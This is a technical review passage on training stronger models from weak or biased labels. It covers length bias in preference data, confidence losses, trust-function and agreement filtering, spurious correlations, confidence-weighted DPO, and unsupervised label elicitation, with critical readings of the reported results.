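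### Why balancing the batch doesn't help

On preference data, the half-and-half threshold makes the student prefer the first reply in half of each batch's pairs. But the order of the two replies is arbitrary, as Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC-Align*.

Suppose a student prefers the longer reply in all 32 pairs of a batch, and the longer reply comes first in 16 of them. The student answers "first" 16 times and "second" 16 times, so the batch is balanced and the threshold changes nothing.

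If the longer reply always came first, the same rule would force half the answers to favour the shorter reply. It would also cancel a constant length bonus, because adding the same amount to every gap doesn't change how the pairs rank. But developers would need to know about the bias in advance and assume that the longer reply is better in exactly half of all pairs.

### What changes when pairs share parameters

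The worked example fits each pair separately, but a real network can't do this because the parameters that score one long reply also score the others. A slightly larger example shows some of the consequences.

Suppose every pair contains one long and one short reply. The long reply is better by 0.6 in half the pairs, and the short one is better by 0.6 in the rest. The annotators again add 1.0 for length. The student's reward has two adjustable parts, a weight on quality and a bonus for long replies. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.5.

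| Reward | Weight on quality | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 0 |
| Plain training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence loss, student ranks both kinds correctly | 2.70 | 0.77 |
| Confidence loss, student always prefers the longer reply | 0.84 | 1.89 |

Even the student that ranks every pair correctly keeps a bonus for length. The other student gives length nearly twice the bonus the annotators did, and also gives less weight to quality.

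The correct ranking can still persist when there are only two kinds of pairs, but it is less secure when the differences in quality vary smoothly and are evenly spread around zero. A student with no length bonus ranks the longer reply higher in half of the pairs, while the labels rank it higher more often. The average target is therefore above one half, and the best fit includes a small bonus for length. This bonus reverses the student's ranking on pairs where the shorter reply was only just better. The reversed rankings feed into the next round of targets and raise the bonus further. In a rough calculation with normally distributed differences and $\alpha = 0.5$, the student ends up with nearly the same rankings as the biased majority.

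Real networks are more flexible than this two-part reward but less flexible than a model that fits every pair separately. For instance, they may be able to treat length differently for factual questions and essays. But sharing parameters across pairs makes the favourable outcome in the worked example harder to maintain.

### Biased teachers in ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues tested a related situation, in which a small set of human preferences supplements a large set of labels from a biased teacher model. Their method mixes the gradients from the two sets and adjusts the mixture during training. If $B$ is the average difference between the two gradients and $a$ is the method's correction towards the human labels, the remaining bias is $(1-a)B$. With plentiful teacher labels, the best choice is

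$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples in a batch and $S$ is the part of the human gradient's variance that the teacher's labels can't explain. The correction should grow as the teacher's bias grows. More teacher labels reduce random variation but leave $B$ unchanged, and measuring $B$ requires examples that both the teacher and people have labelled.

In a simulation, the true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features, and the teacher's weights were wrong in one fixed direction. Students had 50 human labels and 5,000 from the teacher. When the bias was small, training on the teacher's labels alone was about as good as the adaptive method. As the bias increased, the adaptive method relied more on the human labels, and accuracy declined gradually.

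Even the largest bias in this simulation was mild. The vector of true weights typically has length 4.5, and the error added to it has length at most 1. At that maximum, the teacher would rank only about 7% of pairs incorrectly, so the simulation is a weak test of biases strong enough to reverse many preferences.

A second experiment used real reward models as teachers. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with only its scoring head trainable. It had human preferences for 5% of the data, and with those alone it reached an accuracy of 0.66.

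| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Student, all labels pooled | Student, adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scoring head | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

With the two weakest teachers, pooling the teacher's labels with the others was worse than discarding them. That result fits systematic error better than random error, because random flips at a rate of 34% should average out in a large dataset. Frankel and colleagues report that their teachers disagreed with people mostly over features such as verbosity and formatting, which a student can learn. Even the untrained head applies a fixed rule, although it is unrelated to quality.

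The success of the adaptive method is harder to interpret. It gained five points over human labels alone with a teacher that agreed with people only at chance level, and it did better with the 0.74 teacher than with the 0.82 one. In the experiments with random flips, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.77 with 1% human labels and 20% flips, but only about 0.68 in another comparison that used more human labels and fewer flips. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the reported sizes of the gains may be unreliable.

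The experiment also doesn't test self-reinforcement. Its teacher is a separate model that never changes, whereas the confidence loss uses the student's own predictions alongside the labels. The method also treats human preferences as the truth, so if the human labels and the teacher were both biased towards long replies, their gradients would agree and the estimate of $B$ would miss that bias.

### A systematic shift with no direction

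Afsharrad and colleagues used preference labels with seven levels, from −3 (the first reply is much worse) to +3 (much better). In their "systematic shift" test, they moved labels by one level and trained a Llama 8B reward model on them. With every label moved, the model averaged 0.846 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 0.843 when trained on the original labels. These results may seem to show that reward models easily tolerate systematic errors.

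However, each altered label moved up or down with equal probability, so the average stayed the same except for labels at the ends of the scale. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. These changes are random error, whereas a shared taste for length would always move labels towards the longer reply.

The scores at other corruption rates ranged from 0.808 to 0.829 and did not fall steadily as the rate rose, so a difference of two or three points between runs probably means little. Replacing labels with random ones lowered the average more, to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were replaced, 0.757 at a half and 0.722 at three quarters. The model still learned a good deal at those rates, as expected from the earlier argument about random error.

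### Evidence on self-training with a shared bias

A direct test would train a reward model with the confidence loss on preferences that contain a known, shared bias, then compare its choices with unbiased ones. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the claim that a confident student can entrench such a bias rests on the derivation above and on indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from training chatbots in repeated rounds, where each round's preferences influence the next. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that chatbots trained on preferences tend to write longer replies and to favour them. Two common corrections for length had only a limited effect in its repeated training, and the paper argues for preventing the bias as new data comes in. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025)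 warns of a similar problem when a reward model is used to select its successor's training data, because a bias towards length would distort the selection. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

These results show that a bias can grow when a model's judgements feed back into training. They do not isolate the effect of rounding the student's prediction to a yes or no, and in several of them reinforcement learning may have caused the amplification.

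### Why corrections for flipped labels miss it

Several methods try to correct noisy preferences by assuming that annotators flip labels at some fixed rate. Robust DPO is one example. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. If annotators flip labels at a rate $\varepsilon$, the true probability $q$ follows from the observed probability $\tilde q$ by reversing the earlier formula for random flips:

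$$q = \frac{\tilde q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

In the worked pair, the observed probability for the shorter reply is 0.40. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 20% lowers this to 0.34, although the right value is 0.65. The correction moves every probability away from one half, so it strengthens the majority preference, which here is the biased one.

No other single rate would work. To turn 0.65 into 0.40 by flipping alone, annotators would have to flip 84% of the labels on this pair. On a pair in which the longer reply is better by 0.6, the same taste raises its probability from 0.65 to 0.83, which would require an impossible flip rate of −64%. Flips always move probabilities towards one half (or past it), while a taste for length moves them towards the longer reply on every pair.

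Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of correction more broadly in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Methods for noisy labels often assume that error rates are uniform within a class, but annotators make more mistakes on complicated or ambiguous prompts. Estimated noise also varies widely between datasets. An automatic checker flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The higher figure is probably not purely a rate of human mistakes, because Pan and colleagues score replies one at a time, while a "preferred" label depends on the other reply.

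Their own method allows error rates to vary. It leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar replies and trains on the rest. This should catch an isolated mistake. But if annotators consistently overrate long replies, similar replies will have the same inflated labels, and there is no obvious reason the method would remove any of them.

### What a larger gap does to a chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use in their analysis, a reward gap $\Delta$ between two replies multiplies their original odds by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. The table applies this to the worked pair. A value above 1 means that training raises the odds of the longer reply over the shorter one.

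| Reward gap in favour of the shorter reply | Odds of the longer reply, $\lambda = 1$ | Odds of the longer reply, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| +0.60 (true quality) | × 0.55 | × 0.0025 |
| −0.40 (plain training) | × 1.5 | × 55 |
| −1.38 (confidence loss, biased outcome) | × 4.0 | × 1,000,000 |
| +0.85 (confidence loss, correct outcome) | × 0.43 | × 0.0002 |

The smaller penalty is realistic because Frankel and colleagues used 0.1 for the corresponding setting in DPO. Actual training stops well short of the ideal solution, so a real chatbot would not change its odds by a factor of a million. The table still shows how strongly the result depends on the size of the gap, which accuracy does not measure.

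The confidence loss enlarges small gaps the most, so a stronger penalty cannot compensate as it could if every gap grew equally. When the student agrees with a label of 0.9, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises the gap by about a third, from 2.20 to 2.94. In the worked pair, where the annotators narrowly favoured the longer reply, the gap more than tripled. At this setting, the target gap is at least 1.10 whenever the label and the student agree, however narrowly. A modest preference for length matters most when two replies are close in quality, which is also when the confidence loss exaggerates the difference most.

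Plain training can also produce large reward gaps in favour of the wrong response. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs incorrectly, with an average gap of 3.83 and some gaps as large as 20. Their model trained on graded preferences made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50. Part of the difference in gap size may come from scale, because the graded method includes a penalty that keeps rewards small. A fair comparison would put both models' rewards on the same scale or adjust $\lambda$ for each model.

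## Training again only on the examples that are trusted

The confidence loss uses the same weight for every example, so it reinforces the student's lucky guesses as strongly as answers it has learned well. The alternative is to decide for each example whether to train on the supervisor's label, the student's own answer, or neither.

Using the student's answers improves the training labels only on examples where the student is right more often than the supervisor. Finding those examples requires a good way to select them, and building one usually requires some clean labels.

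### Estimating what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question, called P(IK) for "I know". The clean labels come from ARC, a set of school science questions. The student answers each ARC question, and an added output layer learns to predict whether the answer was right. On the target task, each batch then goes through four steps:

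1. The student estimates P(IK) for every question.
2. Where the estimate is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label.
3. The other weak labels move slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the batch.
4. The student trains on the resulting labels with plain cross-entropy, while continuing to practise P(IK) on ARC.

The third step, graph smoothing, replaces a weak label $w$ with

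$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,\bar{l},$$

where $\bar{l}$ is an average of the batch's labels that gives more weight to questions the student represents similarly. This is a weak correction. Even if all the similar questions had the label "yes", it could turn a "no" into a "yes" only if $w$ was already above 0.44.

The experiments used GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B to supervise Qwen 14B on three datasets converted to yes-or-no questions. BoolQ contains questions about short passages, and SciQ and CosmosQA are the science and reading-comprehension datasets from earlier experiments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

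| | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen | BoolQ, Qwen | CosmosQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Plain training | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

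The selective method had the highest accuracy in all six cases. On BoolQ with GPT-2 labels, the confidence loss left the student below its supervisor, while the selective method put it almost four points above. Some margins are tiny, though. On BoolQ with Qwen labels, the selective method beat the best alternative loss by 0.06 points, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

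Much of the gain also came from the training on ARC rather than from selecting labels. The researchers trained one version on ARC in the same way but never used its estimates to choose labels. With the Qwen supervisor, that version achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over plain training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. The confidence loss had no extra training on ARC, so the comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to it.

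The selector can learn from clean labels on a different task, as long as that task resembles the target. After training on ARC alone, the selector ranked a question the student could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. This fell to 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense, and to 48% on GSM8K's mathematics problems, slightly below chance. The selector therefore failed on the task that differed most from its training data, which is a serious weakness in a method meant for tasks too hard for people to label.

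It is also unclear how far P(IK) measures knowledge. The paper prints six examples, each a question with a proposed answer that the student must accept or reject. In the three with scores near 100%, the proposed answer is correct. In the three with scores near 13%, it is plausible but wrong, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. A classifier that only recognised correct answers would give the same scores, but six examples are too few to show whether P(IK) measures more than that.

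If the supervisor and the student both give the same wrong answer, the method trains on it regardless of the classifier's output. The method uses the student's answer when P(IK) is high and the supervisor's when it is low, but here the two are the same. Smoothing could help only if the weak label was close to evenly split between answers.

### Predicting whether the supervisor is right

Leaving out doubtful examples can at least avoid some shared mistakes. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) choose which examples to leave out by assessing the supervisor's labels, without using the student's predictions. The supervisor first answers questions that have clean labels, and the researchers record its last-layer hidden state at the final word or symbol of each answer. They then train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from that hidden state whether the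 answer was right. The trust function gives each weak label on new questions a score between 0 and 1, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. For multiple-choice questions, the trust function learned from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and selected labels on five other datasets. For mathematics, it learned from one set of problems and selected answers for a harder set, and the students were then tested on problems from the AIME competition. For chess, it learned from some Lichess puzzles and selected the supervisor's moves on others. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the largest students.

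| Task and models | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Trusted labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
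| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on trusted labels often worked about as well as training on clean ones, and it worked better for Qwen models on chess. For OLMo models on chess, trusted labels recovered little of the advantage that clean labels had over unfiltered ones. On multiple choice and mathematics, the students scored far above their supervisors even before training, so beating the supervisor there is weak evidence that training helped. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure gains from the untrained student's score. By that measure, unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible gain for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on multiple choice. PGR, which starts from the supervisor's score, would be 97%.

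The "clean labels" column falls a little short of a strong ceiling, because those students trained on the same number of examples as the others, while someone who had clean labels would normally train on all of them. For multiple choice, the number of examples was the number of labels the supervisor got right, up to 2,000. The researchers needed the target task's clean labels to set that number, but they didn't use them to pick individual examples.

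Some of the multiple-choice results also look suspiciously good. The trust functions separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on both ARC datasets and on OpenBookQA, another science test, with an AUC of at least 0.996. The AUC was lower on SciQ (0.78 for the OLMo supervisor and 0.85 for the Qwen one) and on SocialIQA, which covers social situations (0.69 and 0.76). A likely explanation is that MMLU's auxiliary training split, which has roughly 100,000 questions, includes questions from other datasets, among them ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust functions were trained on that split, their training data contained the correct answers to many of the questions they were evaluated on. The lower figures are probably a better guide to performance on new questions.

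To test whether filtering helped in chess because the trust function favoured easier puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained other students on unfiltered labels from equally easy ones. The easier puzzles accounted for most of the gain in a student of 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 22.1% with ordinary unfiltered labels, 24.8% with unfiltered labels from easier puzzles and 25.4% with trusted labels. They did not help the two largest students. The researchers also replaced the trusted moves with the dataset's official solutions, which changed fewer than 5% of the labels and made every student slightly worse. A chess engine rated many of the replaced moves above the official ones, so the official solutions contained errors too.

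A trained student can supervise the next model. On chess, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2% at the end of a chain of Qwen models, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly.

### How many clean labels trust requires

On chess, the AUC of a trust function rose from 0.76 with 100 clean training examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The clean examples must have the same format as the target task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

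Choosing how many labels to keep requires more clean data, this time from the target task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small sample and finding a score threshold above which few labels are wrong. If $n$ checked labels lie above a given threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above the threshold is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

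Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 150 checked labels above the threshold, even if all of them are right. In the researchers' example, the chosen threshold kept about 16% of the labels, so getting 150 above it would mean checking more than 900. The guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens it.

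Filtering can increase the share of labels that reflect a supervisor's misconception. Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, 200 through scattered slips and 100 because the supervisor believes something false. If the clean examples never exposed that belief, the supervisor's hidden states for those 100 labels may look just like those behind correct answers. If the filter then removes 180 of the slips and 200 correct labels but none of the 100, the error rate falls from 30% to 19%, while the share of labels reflecting the false belief rises from 10% to 16%. Plain training on the remaining labels teaches the student that belief, or leaves it uncorrected if the student already holds it.

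A human labeller has no hidden states to record, so another signal would have to be used instead, such as response times or the labeller's track record on similar items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

### Keeping labels on which two supervisors agree

Selecting examples by agreement between supervisors requires no clean labels. For the multiple-choice tasks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only examples on which two supervisors gave the same answer. Compared with training on unfiltered labels, this raised the scores of the two larger OLMo students by 1.6 and 2.0 points, but lowered those of the three largest Qwen students by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

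These mixed results are unsurprising, because language models often make the same mistakes and an agreement filter keeps every error that both supervisors make. Uzunoğlu and colleagues judged only final answers and did not test any filter on step-by-step supervision, where each step of a solution gets its own label.

### When one group is rare

A shared misconception often comes from data in which some kinds of examples are rare. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background but fail on a duck standing in a field. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies the effect of this kind of imbalance in the supervisor's data, the student's data or both.

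Let $\ell$ be the share of untypical examples in the supervisor's clean training data, $u$ their share in the data it labels for the student, and $t$ their share in the test. The paper analyses linear models that learn from fixed features. If the student has plenty of weak labels, and represents the background quite differently from its supervisor, the errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + m\,(t-\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m\,(u-\ell)^2.$$

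Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $m$ measures how sharply those features separate typical from untypical examples. The table uses $p = 2$, $m = 10$ and a balanced test ($t = 0.5$).

| Untypical share, supervisor's data | Untypical share, student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
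| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The student does best when its data have the same mix as its supervisor's, even if that mix is badly unbalanced. Roughly, the supervisor's background-related mistakes cancel out over data with its own mix but leave a consistent error over any other. Balancing only the student's data triples the student's error in this example, because many of the added photographs are of the kind the supervisor labels poorly. In the last row, the student ends up worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not fix that.

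The researchers checked this on four image datasets with up to 10 pairs of pretrained vision models, training only the final classification layer. With an unbalanced supervisor, balancing the student's data reduced the student's gain in average accuracy for 7 to 9 of the 10 pairs, depending on the dataset. With a balanced supervisor, adding untypical examples to the student's data increased the gain for 7 to 10 of the pairs.

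### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

In the paper's remedy, the student first trains on all the weak labels. The researchers then keep the 20% to 100% of examples on which it is most confident and train it again on those. This second round still uses the supervisor's labels, so the student's confidence affects only which of them are used.

The second stage uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that tolerates wrong labels better than the usual one. If the student gives the label a probability $p_y$, the loss is

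$$L = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For two classes, the pull towards the label works out as $p_y^{\,q}(1-p_y)$, compared with $1-p_y$ for cross-entropy.

| Student's probability for the label | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, $q = 0.2$ | Pull, $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
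| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At $q = 0.7$, a label to which the student gives a very low probability influences training little more than one to which it already gives a high probability, much as with reverse cross-entropy.

Retraining improved average accuracy over plain weak training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, which shows nine kinds of object against matching or mismatched backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds and backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21%. Retraining also beat the confidence loss on Waterbirds, where its relative improvement in average accuracy was five to six percentage points higher.

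Selecting the student's most confident examples can reduce bias by removing many that the supervisor mislabelled. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, the most confident examples were almost all typical ones, such as waterbirds on water, and nearly all had correct labels. Selecting them threw out many of the mislabelled ducks in fields. It also brought the student's mix of examples closer to the supervisor's, which should help, according to the theory. Without this selection, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 4.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points. Switching the loss back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered them by only 1.0 and 2.4 points.

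Discarding most untypical examples, perhaps surprisingly, improves accuracy on them. In the remaining photographs, the bird and the background indicate the same answer, so the student can't learn from the labels which of the two to use. It has to favour the bird because of what it learned in pretraining. The theory accounts for this by assuming that the student separates the object from its background better than the supervisor does. Without that advantage, a student could learn the background just as easily.

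The method doesn't need a record of which group each example belongs to, but it still uses clean data. The researchers searched over the share of examples to keep and the value of $q$, and took any validation set they needed from the balanced, correctly labelled test data. They also capped the share at 60% when the supervisor was the unbalanced one, but someone without information about the groups could not know to do this.

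If the student confidently misclassifies ducks in fields, and the supervisor mislabels them in the same way, those photographs pass the filter. The noise-tolerant loss does not help, because the student's predictions already match the labels. Retraining then makes the student more confident in the mistake.

### When self-training drops a misleading feature

An older result suggests that a student could lose such a bias without any labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei, Kumar and Ma, 2020) studies a classifier that has learned to rely partly on a misleading feature. The classifier then trains on unlabelled data to make its own predictions more confident, as in entropy minimization.

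As a simplified example, suppose a student scores a photograph by adding 2 points for a waterbird's shape and 1 for a watery background, and subtracting the same amounts for a landbird's shape and a land background. If half of the unlabelled photographs have a mismatched background, those photographs get scores of size 1, the rest get scores of size 3, and the average entropy is 0.39. Moving all the weight to the bird's shape, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed at $\sqrt5$, gives every photograph a score of size 2.24 and lowers the average entropy to 0.32, so the student here becomes more confident by ignoring the background.

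The same arithmetic can instead increase a student's reliance on the background. A student that starts with weight 1 on shape and 2 on background becomes most confident by moving all its weight to the background. If background and bird match in every photograph, even the better student increases its weight on the background from 1 to 1.58.

The theorem requires the misleading feature to be unrelated to the correct answer in the unlabelled data, even though the two were related in the original training data. The initial classifier must also be reasonably accurate, because the objective has other solutions that rely on the misleading feature. The proof covers only linear classifiers, with misleading features that follow a normal distribution and useful features drawn from a mixture of log-concave distributions, which each have a single peak.

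This theory favours balanced unlabelled data, whereas the study of group imbalance found that balancing could hurt. The two results are compatible because the students learn from different labels. Chen and colleagues' classifier stops using its original labels and trains on its own predictions, while the student in the later study keeps training on its supervisor's labels, which are least accurate on the examples that balancing adds.

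For preferences, the corresponding condition would require a set of reply pairs in which length is unrelated to quality, and a student that already relies more on quality than on length. Checking both would require clean labels. The theorem also does not cover the confidence loss, because that loss keeps the biased labels in its target. The outcome would depend on where the student starts, as in the worked case of length bias.

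### Confidence weights for preference labels

Discarding examples wastes whatever information they contain, and a smaller weight may be enough. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on human comparisons and use it to label the remaining pairs of replies. A larger model then learns from these labels through DPO or a related method, with each pair weighted by

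$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - 1,$$

where the rewards come from the small model. The weight is 0 when the two replies score equally and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

In the main comparison, the small model had human labels for 30% of the data. Weighting the weak labels raised the larger models' scores by an average of 3.4 points over leaving them unweighted, across three datasets, three training methods and two pairs of models. Weighting all the labels also worked better than keeping only the most confident 30%, with an average score of 72.3 against 68.5 in six settings. The best cutoff varied between datasets, so anyone using a filter would have to search for it.

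Afzali and colleagues also report that students trained this way usually beat students trained on human labels for all the data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the students were scored against different starting versions. Each student's score is the share of its replies that a separate reward model rated above those of its own starting version, and the researchers had first trained each starting version on the replies chosen by its own labeller. People did not judge the results, and each figure comes from a single run. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the small models agreed with human choices only about 63% of the time.

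Burns and colleagues had tried a simple confidence filter in 2023. They found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor. The form of the labels may partly explain the difference. Burns and colleagues generally used soft labels, which already express doubt, whereas Afzali and colleagues turn each comparison into a definite choice and then weight it. If $w$ is the supervisor's probability for the chosen reply and $p$ the student's, the two pulls are

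$$\text{soft label: } w - p, \qquad \text{weighted hard label: } (2w-1)(1-p).$$

When the student is undecided ($p = 0.5$), the soft label and the weighted hard label push it equally. Weighting thus restores the information about doubt that a hard label loses. Later in training the two diverge, because the soft label stops pushing when $p$ reaches $w$, while the weighted label keeps pushing towards certainty.

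The small model's confidence reflects any taste it has learned from its human labellers. In the earlier example, the longer reply is better by 0.6 in half the pairs and worse by 0.6 in the other half, and the labellers add 1.0 for length. A small model that reproduces their preferences chooses the longer reply in every pair, so half of its labels are wrong. It gives the correct labels a weight of 0.66 and the wrong ones 0.20, which raises the weighted accuracy from 50% to 77%. Keeping only the more confident half would raise accuracy to 100%, but all of those labels would still favour the longer reply, so a student could fit them perfectly by learning only to choose the longer reply.

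## Chat reward models trained with few or no human labels

Filtering and reweighting leave many of the supervisor's labels in the training data, so a bias that the labellers share can survive. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the supervisor. A pretrained model labels the examples, and the researchers then train it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another.

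### How the search works

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives every set of labels a score:

$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

To get each probability, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and ask for the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. The sum is highest when the model can predict each label from the others. $I$ is the number of contradictions under simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

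The rules are needed because a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, the search almost always ended with such a set when it ran without the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other.

The June 2025 version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the search with sums. Suppose the labelled set so far contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked true. The next step runs as follows:

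1. The algorithm draws a new statement, "5 + 5 = 10", and the model labels it true.
2. That contradicts the label on "5 + 5 = 8", so the algorithm lists the label combinations for these two statements that avoid a contradiction.
3. It scores each combination and takes the best.
4. If the score has risen, the new set replaces the old one. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, the new set replaces the old one with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls during the run.

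The probabilities in this table are invented. Each is the chance the model gives a label after seeing the other two.

| 5 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Probabilities | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | −3.73 |
| False | False | True | 0.70, 0.10, 0.40 | −3.58 |
| False | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 |

If the two original labels had probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60, their log probabilities summed to −2.81. In the last row, the sum is higher by 2.66, or 133 after multiplying by $\alpha$, so the algorithm accepts the new label and corrects the old mistake at the same time.

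Even a correct label can lower the score, because every label adds a negative term. A new label with probability 0.9 that leaves the others unchanged lowers the score by 5.3 points. With the published settings, the algorithm accepts such a label 59% of the time at the first step, when $T$ is 10, but only about 5% of the time at step 100. This is presumably why the researchers sometimes reduce $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

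The search normally starts from about eight random labels. When all of the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the search can revisit earlier labels.

The score does not measure whether the labels are correct, however. Suppose the model can predict labels with 99% confidence when they all favour the longer reply, and with 90% confidence when they all favour the better one. Over 1,000 pairs, the sums of log probabilities are about −10 and −105. Neither set of labels contradicts itself, so the labels that favour the longer reply get the higher score.

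*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect good results anyway. It treats coherence as a pull towards outputs that are already likely under the pretrained model, and argues that this model is the best available guide because it was trained on the largest available sample. That is reassuring where true answers are the likely ones in human writing, but popular misconceptions can also be likely under the model.

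### Comparisons with clean and human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Who or what settled the test answers | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Clean labels | Ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | Known solutions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking the steps | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | – |
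| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | The benchmark's answer key | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | The authors' own statements | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 | – |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | A majority of four people | 68.0 | 65.2 | – | 65.5 |

On the three tasks with clean labels, the model's own labels came within about a point of the clean ones. On Alpaca, where one annotator labeled each training pair, the model's labels beat the annotators' by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. That lead is modest, though *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* calls the result substantial.

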